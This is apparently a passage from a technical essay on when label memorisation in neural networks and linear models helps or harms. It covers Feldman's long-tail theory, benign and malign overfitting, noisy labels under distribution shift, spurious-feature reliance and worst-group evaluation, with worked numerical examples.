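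Similar experiments estimate a model's total storage capacity. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) reports 3.5 to 3.6 bits per parameter, while *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 with random labels and a different family of Transformers. Even at the lower figure, 10,000 coin-toss labels would fit into about 13,000 parameters. Limited capacity will therefore rarely stop a modern network from memorising the added labels, so a low score on them will usually be due to how the network is trained.

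## Judging whether the memorisation does harm

A model that has memorised labels can still predict new examples well. Two models might fit every label in a training set where accuracy without memorisation is limited to 90%, yet one could get 90% of new examples right and the other 60%. The harm depends on how memorising one label changes the model's answers to other inputs, and on which inputs the model receives in use.

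### Memorising rare cases can help

Feldman argues that a model sometimes has to memorise labels to predict well. He treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations, such as photographs of one bird species in foliage. A few subpopulations are common and many are rare, so many appear only once in the training set. If a model cannot infer the label of such an example from the rest of the data, it can fit the example only by memorising the label.

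The memorised label will help with later examples of the same kind if roughly one example in n comes from the subpopulation, but it is useless if the example is an oddity that will hardly ever recur. A single example looks the same in both cases, so a training method can get the benefit only by memorising the oddities too.

By Feldman's theorem, a method's expected error exceeds the lowest attainable error by at least τ₁ times the expected number of lone examples that its model gets wrong. Here τ₁ is the average frequency of the subpopulations that appear exactly once in the training data.

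His numerical example has 50,000 training examples and 50,000 subpopulations, with the i-th most common subpopulation having a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the training examples are each the only one from their subpopulation, and τ₁ is about 0.47/n. With ten balanced classes, even the best method has an error of about 15%, because many new examples come from subpopulations that are missing from the training set. A method that does not fit the lone examples has an error about seven percentage points higher.

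Every label in this basic model is correct, so the Bayes error is zero and training accuracy cannot exceed the Bayes-optimal accuracy. It can once some labels are wrong. Feldman shows that the added error from not fitting a lone example is then multiplied by the difference between the probability that its observed label is right and the probability of the next most likely label. With two equally common classes and 20% of labels flipped, that difference is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so memorising lone examples still reduces error on average, even though some of their labels are wrong. But if a mislabelled example has many similar, correctly labelled examples, a model can learn the right label from them, and memorising the wrong one can do harm.

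The experimental support is modest. When Feldman and Zhang removed the 32% of ImageNet training images with memorisation scores of at least 0.3, test accuracy fell by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points for a random set of the same size. Feldman also cites results for differential privacy, which limits the effect of any one example on the trained model. The technique lowered accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on MNIST and from 92.8% to 82.7% on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, but it also adds noise to training, which could account for some of the loss. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) questions how closely the theoretical settings resemble typical datasets.

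The argument also depends on what Feldman calls coupling, which means that fitting one example changes the model's predictions for others from the same subpopulation. Memorised minority examples may lack this coupling. A network that recognises one camel on grass by the sensor noise in its image is no more likely to recognise the next camel on grass, and in Bayat and colleagues' theorem the model gets every new minority example wrong.

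### Fitting noise without spoiling other predictions

Memorising labels can also do no harm, even when it doesn't help. *Benign Overfitting under Heterogeneous Input Fusion* (2026) calls overfitting benign when, over a sequence of learning problems with more and more examples, the model fits all the training labels exactly and its expected error on new data still approaches the lowest possible. *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems* (2026) explains why this happens in linear regression. Replacing one example can change the fitted model noticeably, but mostly in directions that contribute little to the average prediction error.

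In the earlier calculation, a linear model scored every example +1 or −1 by its background and memorised 100 exceptions among 1,000 examples, using 1,000 random numbers per example. Memorising them added 0.40 to the squared size of its weights. On a new example, the extra weights add a random amount to the score, with a standard deviation of √0.40, or 0.63. This reverses the answer based on the background for about 6% of new examples. With 10,000 random numbers per example, training accuracy is the same, but the standard deviation is only 0.2 and the memorised labels almost never change an answer.

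Feldman and Zhang point out that, under the conditions for benign overfitting, standard methods that do not fit every label predict equally well. The results on benign overfitting therefore explain why fitting noise can be harmless, but they give no reason to do it.

Overfitting is called "benign" based only on how the network performs on new data from the training distribution. If a network trained on pooled Colored MNIST followed colour and memorised every exception, its overfitting would count as benign, even though the network would fail once most of the colours were reversed.

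### When the best predictor overfits

Cheng and Barber asked when the best available predictor has to overfit. In their model, n observed values are y = Xθ + noise, where X holds the inputs, θ holds at least n coefficients drawn from a known prior distribution, and the noise has variance σ². The Bayes estimator, which is the average of θ given the data and the prior, predicts new data best.

Two properties of the prior bound its training error. V is the average squared size of the true values Xθ. J is their Fisher information, which measures how sharply their probability density varies. For any prior with a smooth, positive density,

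σ⁴/(V + σ²) ≤ training error of the Bayes estimator ≤ σ⁴/(1/J + σ²).

As the noise shrinks, the Bayes estimator's training error approaches Jσ⁴, a vanishing fraction of the σ² that a predictor has if it does not overfit. Cheng and Barber draw two conclusions:

- If σ² is at most 1/J, memorisation is necessary. Any estimator with a training error above Jσ⁴ predicts worse than the best one.
- If σ² is at least V, heavy overfitting is harmful. Any estimator with a training error below σ² − V predicts worse than the best one.

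Between these thresholds they found no simple rule. When the true values are independent and normal with variance 1, V and 1/J are both 1 and the two bounds coincide:

| Noise variance σ² | Training error of the best estimator | Share of the noise variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 0.009 | 9% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 10 | 9.1 | 91% |

Prior information can reverse the answer. Suppose we know which few coefficients are nonzero, and there are a tenth as many of them as there are examples. At σ² = 0.01, the best estimator's training error is then about 90% of the noise variance instead of 1%, because with so few unknowns we can use the other examples to detect the noise in each observation. Without this knowledge, an observation with little noise is itself the best evidence about the true value, and a model that departs from it loses information.

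"Necessary" here means necessary for the best possible prediction, and avoiding memorisation can add only a little error. Cheng and Barber derive a lower bound on this extra prediction error from the gap between an estimator's training error and that of the best estimator. With independent normal coefficients, twice as many coefficients as examples, and σ² = 0.01, an estimator that does not overfit has an extra prediction error of at least 0.0013. The lowest possible prediction error in that setting is at least 0.5.

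The Bayes estimator remains the best even if the inputs are correlated differently in new data, as long as the coefficients stay the same. This applies to a background that is correlated with the core feature but has no effect of its own on the label. In Colored MNIST, colour is a copy of the label and the relation between them changes, so the result does not apply.

### When fitting every label rules out invariance

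In *Malign Overfitting*, Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022) proved that fitting all the training data can prevent a model from ignoring the spurious feature. Their data have two equally common labels and Gaussian noise in many dimensions. The core signal is the same in every environment. The spurious signal has a strength θ between −1 and 1, which is 1 in the first training environment and θ₂ in the second. They measure robust error, the highest error at any θ in that range, including negative values, where the correlation is reversed.

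The theorem covers linear classifiers that fit every training label with a margin of at least γ, measured relative to the typical length of an input. The margin can be as small as we like, but the theorem excludes γ above 1/(4√N), where N is the total number of examples. Each environment must have more than 65 examples (N₁ and N₂), and θ₂ must be greater than −N₁γ/√(288N₂). Some choice of signal strengths, noise and dimension then makes all of the following true, each with a probability of at least 99%:

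- A two-stage method finds a classifier with a robust error below any target set in advance.
- A simple average of the training examples, each multiplied by its label, fits every label with a margin above 1/(4√N).
- Any classifier learned from the data that fits every label with margin γ has a robust error of at least 50%.

With 800 and 100 examples in the two environments and the largest allowed γ, θ₂ must be above about −0.04. The theorem therefore allows the second environment to lack the spurious correlation, but not to clearly reverse it. It can cover every value of θ₂ only if one environment is far larger than the other. With 66 examples in the second environment, the first would need about 304,000.

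The proof relies on the inputs being high-dimensional. A learning method can find the signal directions only through the training examples, so its classifier is in effect a weighted sum of them. To fit the first environment's examples with a margin, the sum has to give them enough weight, and each one contains the spurious signal. If that signal is strong enough, the classifier depends on it at least as much as on the core signal. At some θ the two signals cancel, and the classifier does no better than chance. A classifier that used only the core signal could also fit every label, but the data are not enough to identify it.

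The two-stage method trains one classifier per environment, using half of that environment's data. It then uses the other half to choose two weights for combining the classifiers, so that positive examples get the same average score in both environments. The classifiers may fit their training examples perfectly, but the second stage has little room to overfit because it chooses only two numbers, using data the classifiers weren't trained on.

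In simulations, Wald and colleagues compared the two-stage method with five others designed to remove spurious features. As the dimension grew, all five began to fit every training label, and their robust accuracy fell towards that of ordinary training. The two-stage method did not fit every label and stayed robust. In an ordinary linear model trained on Waterbirds, a penalty for unequal error rates on the two backgrounds stopped working once the model had about 1,000 features and fitted the training set. In the two-stage method, the same penalty narrowed the gap by 20% on average at every model size.

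The theorem proves only that such cases exist for linear classifiers, not that every model with 100% training accuracy relies on a shortcut. The memorisation test would also miss the harm in these cases, because the core signal almost determines the label. The all-features limit is therefore close to 100%, and training accuracy can barely exceed it.

### Noisy labels can make the usual accuracy check misleading

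Models that are more accurate on new data from the training distribution are often more accurate on shifted data too. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2025) showed that fitting noisy labels can reverse this relationship.

In one study, researchers trained networks to zero training error on versions of Colored MNIST with different shares of flipped labels, then tested them on images with clean labels and a weaker colour correlation. Accuracy on the training distribution and accuracy on the shifted images rose together when 0% or 15% of the labels were flipped. At 20% and 25%, the networks that did better on the training distribution did worse on the shifted images.

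A larger experiment used satellite images in which the region was correlated with the label. Sanyal and colleagues trained more than 400 networks, in some cases after corrupting labels with probability 0.5:

| Training labels | Every training label fitted? | Relation between the two accuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Yes | Positive |
| Noisy | Yes | Negative |
| Noisy | No | Positive, but weaker than with clean labels |

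The networks in the last row stopped training early, had stronger regularisation or were narrower. Their training data still had noisy labels and a spurious correlation, so fitting all the noise seems to be what reversed the relationship.

The theory concerns linear classifiers whose inputs have a few signal features, which determine the true label, and many nuisance features, which do not. Fitting wrong labels puts weight on nuisance features. A shift that moves those features against their weights can then overturn correct answers, even though the signal is unchanged. Suppose the weights are equal in size and the shift moves each nuisance feature the wrong way by half a standard deviation on average. If the classifier's largest score is half the average amount by which the shift lowers the score, the lower bound on the chance of overturning a positive answer is 27% with 10 nuisance features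 and 96% with 100.

More data can make memorisation more harmful, because a fixed rate of label noise produces more wrong labels to fit. In linear simulations with noisy labels, larger training sets raised accuracy on the training distribution but lowered it on the shifted one.

### Shortcut use and memorisation are separate faults

A model can rely on a shortcut because the shortcut improves its predictions. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) studies linear regression in which the label depends only on the core features, plus noise, but the spurious features are correlated with the core ones. It measures reliance on the spurious features by replacing an example's core features with those of an unrelated example, keeping its spurious features, and calculating the covariance between the model's prediction and the original label.

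Without regularisation, and with enough examples to determine every coefficient, the expected reliance on the spurious feature is zero. A ridge penalty, which discourages large weights, makes it positive. Bombari and Mondelli proved that the penalty with the lowest test loss on the training distribution lies in a range where reliance is positive and increases with the penalty. The proof assumes that the core features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and that there are many more examples than input dimensions.

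An example with two features shows why. Suppose the core and spurious features each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, their true weights are 1 and 0 respectively, the noise variance is 1, and there are 20 examples. If the sample has exactly this correlation, a ridge penalty of 0.1 gives the spurious feature an average weight of 0.14. The table shows the expected squared error on new data, excluding label noise.

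| Correlation in new data | No penalty | Penalty of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8, as in training | 0.100 | 0.081 |
| 0 | 0.278 | 0.193 |
| −0.8 | 0.456 | 0.305 |

Without the penalty, the spurious weight is zero on average but has a standard deviation of 0.37, because the model fits more of the noise. The penalty reduces the standard deviation to 0.26. It lessens memorisation but adds a systematic shortcut, and in this example the net effect is a lower loss even when the correlation is reversed. Bombari and Mondelli prove that the loss on data with independent features has a lower bound that rises with reliance on the spurious feature, but this does not mean that removing the penalty would lower the actual loss.

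Memorisation and reliance on spurious features can also occur together. Bombari and Mondelli showed that a very wide random-features model trained without a penalty predicts almost exactly like linear regression trained with one. The random-features model can fit every training label and still rely on the spurious features.

A model can memorise training examples even when the data contain no shortcut. In *How Spurious Features Are Memorized*, Bombari and Mondelli (2024) considered backgrounds that are noise unrelated to the label. A model can still link a particular background to the label of its training image, and then predict that label from the background alone. They proved that this effect weakens as the model generalises better. Learning a better general rule may therefore reduce this kind of memorisation, but that rule can itself rely on colour.

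### The measurements that decide a case

Three measurements distinguish these situations: accuracy on fresh data from the training distribution, worst-group error, and accuracy where the correlation is reversed. The table gives them for five idealised models of pooled Colored MNIST. In these models, memorised exceptions do not affect other predictions. In the last column, colour agrees with the label in 10% of images.

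| What the model has learned | Training accuracy | Accuracy on fresh data | Worst-group error on fresh data | Accuracy with colour reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 85% | 85% | 100% | 10% |
| Colour, with all exceptions memorised | 100% | 85% | 100% | 10% |
| Shape | 75% | 75% | 25% | 75% |
| Shape, with all exceptions memorised | 100% | 75% | 25% | 75% |
| Nothing general, with every label memorised | 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

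The gap between training and fresh accuracy measures how much the model has memorised. To find out whether the memorisation did harm, we can train the same network again with earlier stopping or stronger regularisation and compare the two versions on fresh data. If the version that memorised less is more accurate, the extra memorisation was probably harmful on this distribution. If it is less accurate, some of what the first version memorised may have been useful, as in Feldman's argument.

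Worst-group error should be compared with the lowest worst-group error any rule could reach, which is 25% here, because the rule with the best average accuracy may itself fail on minority examples. All the groups need checking, since which ones have the highest error can depend on the classifier. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) analyses an extreme case in which training includes only two of the four combinations of label and spurious feature. The two missing groups have the highest error if the classifier follows the spurious correlation, but the two groups seen in training have the highest error if the classifier goes against it.

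If the held-out examples have group labels, and the pictures within each group would stay the same, we can estimate accuracy under a reversed correlation without a new dataset by reweighting each group's accuracy. A model that gets 98% of majority and 60% of minority examples right scores 94.2% when the spurious feature agrees with the label 90% of the time, and 63.8% when it agrees 10% of the time. If the correlation may change in use, accuracy under the reversed correlation should count when choosing between models, since Sanyal and colleagues show that the model with the best accuracy on fresh data can be the worst after the shift.
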